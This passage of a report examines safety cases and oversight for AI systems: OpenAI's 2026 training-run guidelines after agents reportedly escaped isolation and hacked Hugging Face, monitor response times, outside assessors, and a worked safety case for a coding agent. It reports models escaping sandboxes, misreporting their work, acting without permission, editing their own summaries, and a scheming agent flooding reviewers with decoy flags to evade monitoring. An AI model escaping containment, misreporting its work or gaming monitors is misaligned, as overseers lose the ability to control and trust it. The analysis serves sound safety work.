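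An organisation could easily satisfy that last duty only on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that an organisation chart proves nothing about oversight. The employer needs a named reviewer with the power to decide, stated conditions for stepping in, a way to raise problems, and records of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

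The Act still leaves the employer free to organise its own staff. A supplier may tell recruiters to check every score, but the employer decides whether they have two minutes or ten for each CV. Although NHS standards require hospitals to write their own safety cases, neither article requires this of the employer.

The CV tool's supplier may in turn depend on another company's general-purpose model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XII* page lists what the model's provider must tell companies that build on it, including the model's intended tasks, release date and interactions with outside software. This information helps the supplier keep its records correct, but being told about a new version does not entitle the supplier to keep using the old one.

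artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page gives the postponed dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as machinery. IAPP had written its advice for a deadline of 2 August 2026. An employer that buys a CV tool before December 2027 therefore has to secure the instructions through its contract. It should also negotiate advance notice of model updates and enough time on the old version to finish a retest.

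## OpenAI's safety documentation for training runs in 2026

When an AI developer trains a model, it writes the conditions for its own research environment and its own staff have to follow them, whereas an employer that buys a CV-screening tool has to follow conditions its supplier wrote.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had assumed that isolation would contain its models during research, and Anthropic had made a similar assumption in its misconfigured cyber tests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

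Most safety arguments for AI models concern their release. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. The Hugging Face incident made such explanations more urgent. OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

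The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning because many tasks involve running code or using other tools, so the model can do harm long before its release. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused this kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

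### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI published its first guidelines on documenting training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described that as an "aspirational north star". It said that models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

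The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and AI agents look for faulty tasks in the training data, because a model that scores well by exploiting faults learns to keep doing so. Developers also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which they block the run. They hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders scored the reasoning, the model could learn to make it look harmless, and the monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

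OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking its own test environments, and every service a model could reach, to find gaps in containment. It also wants to store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Investigators of the Cambrian Coast line railway incident lacked such a record because staff had overwritten the event log while restoring the service.

Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

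*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the operational part. Once the training team has written its safety documentation, someone else looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety documentation in performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

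OpenAI recommends that researchers run experiments after a serious incident to find what in the training caused the behaviour. Employees can ask to see the raw transcripts. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions once the investigation ends. It was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

The dissent report is the most promising of these measures because whoever writes it would have the job of asking whether a test could have revealed the flaw. On the Cambrian line, nobody had the job of asking that about Ansaldo's test.

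### Reviews from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also covers deployment. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on the model's alignment. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments. In the internal deployment stage, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Isolation offers less protection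 at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and controls built into the surrounding system. In the external deployment stage, people outside the company can use the model.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. A safety case would frame this question as a claim with operating limits. Oversight is looser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because neither is guaranteed, an assessor can't give them much weight.

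Release reviews can stop a model, as in September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model further reinforcement learning. A model that fails a release review can therefore go back into training, where the conditions on the research environment matter most.

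### Response times and computing power

OpenAI's monitoring works in layers. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript before deciding whether to alert a person. From August, the requirements covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

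Like the nurse who must open a message within 15 minutes, this safeguard depends on people and resources. The figures come from Help Net Security, IT之家 and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and they differ in how much they prove:

| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | From a concern surfacing to an alert | Target |
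| 30 minutes | For staff to rule out a false alarm before they pause the work | Expected practice |
| About 20% | Extra inference compute for the work under monitoring | OpenAI's estimate |
| Within 15 minutes | From the September breach to an alert | Measurement, one live event |
| 3 minutes | From that alert to a person reviewing it | Measurement, same event |
| About 30 minutes | From the July agents' escape to an alert | Replay with the new monitors |
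| 35 seconds | From a stop order to the end of further output | Capability that OpenAI reports |

The alert and the check can each take 30 minutes, so the pause can come an hour after the monitors first detect something odd. An agent that needs 40 minutes from that point to damage an outside system would finish 20 minutes before the pause, even if everyone kept to the conditions. The hour starts only when a concern surfaces, so the agent has longer if the monitors miss its first suspicious action.

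The only live event among the figures occurred on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its isolation. A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, well inside the target, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident is good evidence that the system can work, but very weak evidence of how often it does. To show with 95% confidence that alerts arrive on time in at least 95% of cases, OpenAI would need 59 independent cases without a late one. Weekly unannounced drills with harmless simulated violations could supply them in a little over a year. Drills would also show whether people respond as fast at 4 am on a Sunday, so that OpenAI would not have to assume a prompt response, as Boeing did with pilots.

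In the replay, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. They raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even after another half hour for the false-alarm check, staff would have had over a day to respond. But OpenAI built the monitors after the incident, when it knew what kind of behaviour they had to catch. The replay also didn't test whether staff would have responded in time, since they might have been asleep or busy with other alerts.

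OpenAI's figures do not specify how many staff the condition requires. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The number of alerts matters even more. Suppose the monitors review a million sessions a week and wrongly escalate one harmless session in 10,000. Staff then get about 100 false alarms, which take 50 hours to review at 30 minutes each. If OpenAI raises the monitors' recall and that rate rises to one in 1,000, the false alarms take 500 hours, enough work for more than 12 people. High recall therefore requires more staff, and a team that is too small will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

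The automatic pause in the September guidelines reduces this danger. If nobody is available to acknowledge an alert, the run stops, so OpenAI loses research time but the agent is not left unsupervised. The hospital chatbot that shuts itself off when no nurse is logged in works the same way. Once someone acknowledges the alert, however, the decision again depends on that person having enough time to investigate.

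OpenAI built its 35-second control for stopping a run into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research projects don't have to supply their own. The design is sensible, especially since a "kill switch" had failed to stop an agent in one incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

The 20% figure is relative to the inference compute being monitored, and the actual overhead varies between workloads. If the monitors share a fixed-size cluster with the models they monitor, the models get 1/1.2, or about 83%, of their previous capacity. A research team that is behind schedule could recover the rest by switching the monitors off.

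Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the newest models were not appropriately monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took safety concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. The pauses that followed suggest OpenAI was serious about this, at least in the period soon after the incident.

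### How this compares with a full safety case

OpenAI's guidelines describe what developers should examine before a training run and who should approve it. They do not include a safety argument for any particular run, as a safety case would. An assessor would need a narrower claim to test, such as "Run 12 is safe enough to continue on the isolated cluster until 1 March, provided that a trained responder reviews every priority alert within 30 minutes." The evidence would include drill results, the rota and a record of late responses.

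By November, seven weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI was listing them among the processes it had introduced. The documents may have improved quickly, or OpenAI may be using the term for documents that fall short of its own ideal.

Most of the reviewers work for OpenAI. Railways and aircraft makers also employ many of the people who check their work, but an outside assessor or authority normally has a say before the system enters service. In OpenAI's process, only senior managers have a veto. thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level. The guidelines give auditors enough access to verify the argument, which would be a substantial check if the auditors were independent.

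On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

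The monitoring times depend heavily on the last claim, because if a model can plan an escape without showing it in its reasoning, the monitors may not detect anything until the model acts.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests. It will have access to documents from the safety cases but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

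Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the largest gap in what they will examine. Outsiders would learn something about how models behave and how well monitors detect that behavior, but not whether a person answers alerts in time. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, and response times would be a natural addition.

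### Doubts about the process

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The November agreements fall well short of that. They are brief pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and describes the agreements as a first phase. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilots lead to more.

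Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had dismissed them around the start of October, and they warned that the dismissals could discourage employees from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's reply that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could affect the dissent reports, because employees who fear for their jobs may write mild ones.

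David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only after they occur. He thinks AI labs have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation and should learn from experts in those fields. The guidelines partly address this criticism because they require an argument before a run continues, but OpenAI wrote them after two escapes.

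thezvi calls the guidelines a good list that would be far ahead of current practice, but doubts that carrying out every item would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. One worry is the reliance on listing risks, because a system more capable than its developers might find a route that nobody listed. Another is that the guidelines don't treat an attempt as an incident if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That omission would be costly for a safety case. If an isolated environment blocks 99 of 100 attempts, a developer that counts only escapes records one incident and has little warning that its models keep trying.

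OpenAI cautions that its public incident reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. Any employee can ask the company to publish a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had edited the summaries it used to continue its own work. Without the number of sessions OpenAI searched, readers cannot tell whether the rate was one in 1,000 or one in ten million.

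### Plans for common standards

OpenAI argues for industry-wide standards mainly because precautions put careful companies at a disadvantage. Its pauses slowed its work, and it did not know whether its competitors were taking similar precautions. If every developer had to spend 20% more on monitoring, none would gain an advantage by skipping it. OpenAI also argues that standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

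On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

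The proposed safety organization has the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists its planned tasks: supporting outside tests before deployment, writing rules for incident reports, determining how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Accreditation could help most with the weaknesses in OpenAI's process, if auditors can check whether staff comply with the conditions. In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's own testing centre. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA could keep competitors out, especially developers of open models.

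By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that this becomes harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.

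OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much such gains can depend on the software around a model, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss a large rise in capability. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

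## A coding agent and a record of its application conditions

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and changes software. Unlike OpenAI, a company that buys one gets the model without the staff, monitors or isolated machines that the developer's safety argument may depend on. The company has to build its own safeguards and argue that they are enough.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such an argument for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people in car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to make software development faster and cheaper. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's safety experts and its decision-maker. They chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind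 had published a safety case for it, and they wanted to see whether a customer could reuse that case.

### Why RobotCorp could not reuse the supplier's case

The Google DeepMind case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its users did not intend. According to the case, the model cannot cause severe harm this way inside Google because it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation.

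Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. Its claim covers deployment within Google, where Google's own staff and systems oversee the model. Barrett and colleagues take "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, 100 times what RobotCorp is willing to accept. Reviewers had also raised objections that the case did not address.

The reliance on Google's oversight is the most serious problem because it would affect every customer. A company that licenses the model does not get that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore want AI developers to supply "safety application conditions" with their models, and name the railway standard EN 50129 as one precedent. The developer would also describe the known ways the model fails and identify the configuration that produced its test results. Without such documents, each customer has to work out the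 hazards for itself.

### What RobotCorp assures and what it only relies on

RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as the company has configured it, with a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. It also covers the checks on the agent's code, the physical safeguards on the robots, and the monitoring of the agent's actions in other company systems, such as finance.

The case also relies on several things it does not assure, including the base model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law and the person who makes the decision. RobotCorp can control which version of the model it runs and what that version may access, but it cannot inspect how Google trained the model. An infusion pump maker is in much the same position with an operating system it buys from a supplier.

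The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so a fault the agent introduces today counts even if it injures two people five years from now.

The case divides the 1 in 10,000 between causes. Human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and the agent's mistakes and scheming get 1 in 40,000 each:

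1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

Barrett and colleagues develop only the scheming part in detail. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' software or by acting directly on company systems, for example by diverting money to pay for computing power. The draft allocates the full 1 in 40,000 to the robots' software, leaving nothing for the other route. An equal split would give each route 1 in 80,000. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet set these allocations and that the original 1 in 10,000 was not derived from anything.

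Two main defences stand between bad code and an injury. (A third, the inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind, is due to go in the next version.) The first is a set of controls on the code:

- Every change must correspond to an approved requirement or ticket.
- Several checking tools that work in different ways examine it, on machines that the agent cannot alter.
- A further analysis looks through the agent's whole history for an attack that it has spread over several changes.
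- Two people review each safety-relevant change. The reviewing engineer is not the one who prompted the agent, and does not see the agent's explanation on a first reading.
- If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws all the code that the agent has contributed since the last verified version.

The second defence is physical. The robots have hard limits that software cannot override, and monitoring that works independently of the agent's code.

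Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage, the code controls miss 10% of such attempts, and the physical limits fail to stop the resulting harm once in 4,000 times. The chance of harm is then 0.1 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 40,000, which just meets the allocation. This calculation holds only if the two defences fail independently, which they would not if the agent could change both the code and the limits.

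Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the entire review process. This is a sensible precaution because the defence then does not depend on a person outwitting the agent. However, the case has no results yet for any of the code controls, and all the evidence under them is marked "to be gathered". The analysis of the agent's history also has no established precedent for setting a target.

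If anyone changes the model version, scaffold or permissions, the agent may no longer merge code into the shared codebase. It may only propose changes until it passes the tests again.

### What the decision-maker must understand

The team could not make a case for deployment, so it left that decision to a later meeting. RobotCorp's head of product development first has to decide whether to pay for the controls and the missing evidence. This was a reasonable response to a weak case. But the new decision also requires comparing the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, which the team did not do.

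Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case no longer proves that the people who rely on it understand it, partly because AI can now write one that reads well. They want the decision-maker to show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why they face this decision instead of another. RobotCorp, for example, might have trained its programmers better or bought conventional tools instead.

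For each of the four, the decision-maker has to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. In one proposed test, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the decision-maker has to find it. In another, the expert hypothetically halves the number of available overseers, and the decision-maker predicts which claims weaken. The decision-maker must also write a page explaining the risks to a production-line worker with no background in safety, and someone then checks whether the worker can answer basic questions.

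A busy executive cannot reconstruct every technical argument, so the method allows "warranted deference", in which the decision-maker trusts someone else's understanding of a point and records why. The decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on it. In this case, they do not need to know the internal design of Gemini 2.5 because only its performance matters.

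Two other gaps are harder to excuse. The team member who examined the decision wrote "not at all" beside the derivation of the 1 in 10,000 figure and the cost of delaying deployment, and marked the decision as dependent on both. Under the method's rules, a real decision-maker would have to resolve these gaps, justify trusting someone else on them, or not decide. This result is useful because an ordinary signature on the case would not have revealed either gap. The team designed the tests but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that passing them leads to better decisions.

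### Six conditions for a coding agent

The head of product development needs to understand the conditions, but other people have to make sure they are met day to day. The record below is an illustration made for this report. Several of its conditions come from the case in Barrett and colleagues' paper, but the owners and limits are invented.

| Condition | Claim that rests on it | Owner | How it is checked | What voids it | Fallback |
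|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit: the agent can write only to the product-code repository | The agent cannot alter the checks on its own work | Head of platform engineering | A nightly comparison with the approved permissions, and a weekly attempt to write elsewhere from the agent's account | Any unapproved permission, or a test write that succeeds | Revoke the agent's credentials |
| Operating limit: the agent takes at most 4,000 actions a day | Reviewers can keep up with the flags | Development manager | A counter in the gateway through which all actions pass | A second copy of the agent starts, or actions bypass the gateway | The gateway refuses further actions until the next day |
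| Resource condition: trained reviewers spend 20 hours a day on flagged actions | RobotCorp detects 90% of harmful actions | Review manager | The rota, and a daily count of unreviewed flags | Any flag still unreviewed at the end of the day | Hold flagged actions and lower the action limit to match the staff |
| Resource condition: two engineers who did not prompt the agent review each safety-relevant change | The agent's account of its work does not sway the reviewers | Software safety lead | Names in the merge log, and planted faults every month | One reviewer prompted the agent, or approved without opening the change | The change waits for another reviewer |
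| Tool condition: the model version, scaffold and permissions match the tested set | The test results describe the agent in use | Configuration manager | A record at the start of each session, and 30 fixed tasks every morning | Any difference, including an unannounced update by the supplier | The agent may propose changes but not merge them |
| Tool condition: the code-checking tools keep their tested versions and settings, and the agent has not worked on them | The tools do not share a blind spot with the agent | Verification lead | The tools' change history, and a set of known faults after each update | A change by the agent, or a known fault that the tools now miss | Block merges until engineers have restored and retested the tools |

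The checks do not rely on the agent's own reports, because a faulty agent could report its work incorrectly, just as a screen fed by a faulty program could mislead a signaller about an upload. Running the 30 tasks each morning could reveal an update that the supplier has not announced, although it might miss a subtle one.

Six entries are too few for a real deployment. But railway engineers have found that long lists become hard to manage, so the list should include a new entry only if a claim would fail without it.

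### When reviewers have 12 hours for 20 hours of work

The condition on review hours is the easiest to violate. Suppose the agent takes its 4,000 actions, such as editing a file, running a command or installing a package, in one day. Monitoring software flags 2% of them, or 80 actions, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each flagged action. Reviewing them all takes 80 × 15 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 staff hours. If RobotCorp has only 12 staff hours available, its reviewers can review only 48 of the 80 flagged actions, or 60%.

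Suppose also that the flags catch 90% of harmful actions, that reviewers always recognise a harmful action when they look at it, and that they pick flags at random. With enough staff, RobotCorp detects 90% of harmful actions. With 12 hours, it detects:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%

The share that gets through rises from 10% to 46%, although neither the agent nor the monitoring software has changed. RobotCorp has three straightforward options:

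| Option | What RobotCorp does | Detection | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | Provides 20 review hours a day | 90% | Eight extra staff hours a day |
| Fewer actions | Caps the agent at 2,400 actions, which produce 48 flags | 90% | 40% less work from the agent |
| Weaker claim | Keeps 4,000 actions and 12 hours, and claims 54% | 54% | Other safeguards must make up the difference |

Weakening the claim takes no immediate work, but it affects every claim above it. In the earlier calculation, the code controls missed 10% of attempts and the physical limits failed once in 4,000 times, so the chance of harm from one attempt was 1 in 40,000. If the miss rate is 46%, that chance rises to about 1 in 8,700, which is more than the 1 in 10,000 that RobotCorp allowed for all causes together. Getting back to 1 in 40,000 would require showing that the physical limits fail no more than about once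 in 18,400 times.

Even 20 hours of review time is enough only for an average day. If each action has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, there will be more than 80 flags on nearly half of all days. With 24 hours, reviewers could handle 96 flags, enough for about 97% of days. Alternatively, they could leave a few flags for the next morning, as long as the flagged actions do not take effect in the meantime.

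Holding flagged actions until someone has reviewed them keeps detection at 90% even with 12 hours of staff time. But the queue grows by 32 flags a day, and after five days it contains 160, or 40 hours of work. A project manager with a deadline will want to release the held actions without review. RobotCorp also has to be able to stop an action before it takes effect. It can do this for a merge, but not for a command that has deleted a file by the time it is flagged.

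Reviewers could instead spend nine minutes on each flag and finish all 80 in 12 hours. This would beat a random selection if they still recognised more than 60% of the harmful actions they saw, since 0.90 × 0.60 is again 54%. The company could measure the reviewers' recognition rate by planting faults. Without that measurement, reviewing every flag would look like full compliance no matter how many harmful actions the reviewers missed.

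The assumption of random selection could be wrong in either direction. If reviewers start with the flags that the monitoring software rates most suspicious, and the 48 they review contain 80% of the harmful actions it flagged, detection is 72%. But a scheming agent that has learned how the review works could trigger 80 additional harmless flags within its limit of 4,000 actions. Reviewers would then reach 48 of 160 flags, and detection would fall to 27%. The record therefore needs a limit on flags as well as actions, with a pause when the agent exceeds the flag limit.

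### Nimrod and the problem of paper safety

A company could fill in all six rows and still be unsafe. For example, the RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 had a safety case, but it missed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. Such a leak started a fire on the aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence left the entire safety case to the original manufacturers. No operator or engineer at the aircraft's home base helped write it, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers handed it over during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced.

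The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a reprint of the review's summary, describes the work as having become a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems, the contractor, deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, according to the same summary.

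RobotCorp's draft has no evidence yet for any of its code controls, so by that measure it is worse than Nimrod's safety case. But Barrett and colleagues list the missing evidence and do not ask anyone to approve deployment, whereas Nimrod's customer approved its safety case without knowing how much of it was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases. The record avoids some of them because it is short and names people who work with the agent. It does less to address his complaint that auditors examine the process instead of the substance. An auditor could confirm that the review manager signed the rota every day without discovering that two of the reviewers spent the afternoon in meetings. A witness at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash also complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

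Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about claims that only approximate the truth, such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". RobotCorp's equivalent would be "staff review flagged actions", which is true on a day with 12 hours of staff but leaves out the 32 actions that nobody looked at.

*The Nimrod Review* also describes a 1998 airworthiness report that warned of low staffing and declining experience. At the time, the military's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. An owner who does not control the budget can report such a shortage but cannot correct it.

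### Leveson's criticism and the defenders' replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues more broadly that because a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, people may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main published objections to the method. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also complains that safety work starts too late, concentrates on compliance and treats systems as static, though these complaints apply to more than safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

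Confirmation bias could easily affect the review calculation. The engineer who wrote "reviewers always recognise a harmful action" wanted the total to be 90%. A colleague assigned to find flaws in the claim would ask when anyone had last tested the reviewers.

Defenders of safety cases dispute how far the criticism goes. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support one of Leveson's statements about offshore safety cases. He thinks she gives too much space to Nimrod and too little to researchers who take a different view. But he finds her reminders of the method's limits useful, and notes that she did not set out to prove that safety cases are useless to regulators.

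Others dispute the explanation. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asks why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer from the same bias. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another discussion on the list, knows companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems and sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat them. These are personal observations, but they make it less likely that the safety-case format alone causes the bias. The bias itself remains a concern, since Boeing's assumption about pilots passed through a certification process built mainly on prescribed objectives.

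In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) give the most balanced reply. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Since most other safety activities have no better evidence, Habli and his colleagues think researchers should ask whether and where safety cases work better than the alternatives.

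The British government kept using safety cases after the Nimrod review. It accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority. The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Sujan et al. (2016), who reviewed six British industries, also support the idea behind the proposed name, suggesting that healthcare would do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to demonstrate acceptable safety to a regulator.

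RobotCorp can test its own record without waiting for this research. Each month, someone outside the review team could plant 20 harmless imitations of harmful actions among the agent's work. The company should catch about 18 if its true detection rate is 90%, and about 11 if it is 54%. If it raised an alarm whenever it caught 14 or fewer, it would do so about 95% of the time at the lower rate and about 1% of the time at the higher one. The test does not depend on anyone's signature, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the testers think of.

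### What engineers must be able to veto or change

The test is of little use if nobody can act on a bad result. In the table, the review manager is responsible for the 20-hour condition, but at many companies one executive would set the agent's workload and another would control hiring, leaving the manager no way to ensure the condition is met.

The owner of each condition therefore needs the authority to apply its fallback without asking permission. The review manager should be able to cut the agent's daily limit from 4,000 actions to 2,400 on the morning that two reviewers call in sick. The configuration manager should be able to withdraw merge rights when the morning tasks give strange results, before anyone knows why. Software should apply the fallback automatically where it can, because an engineer may hesitate to stop a colleague's project over a suspicion.

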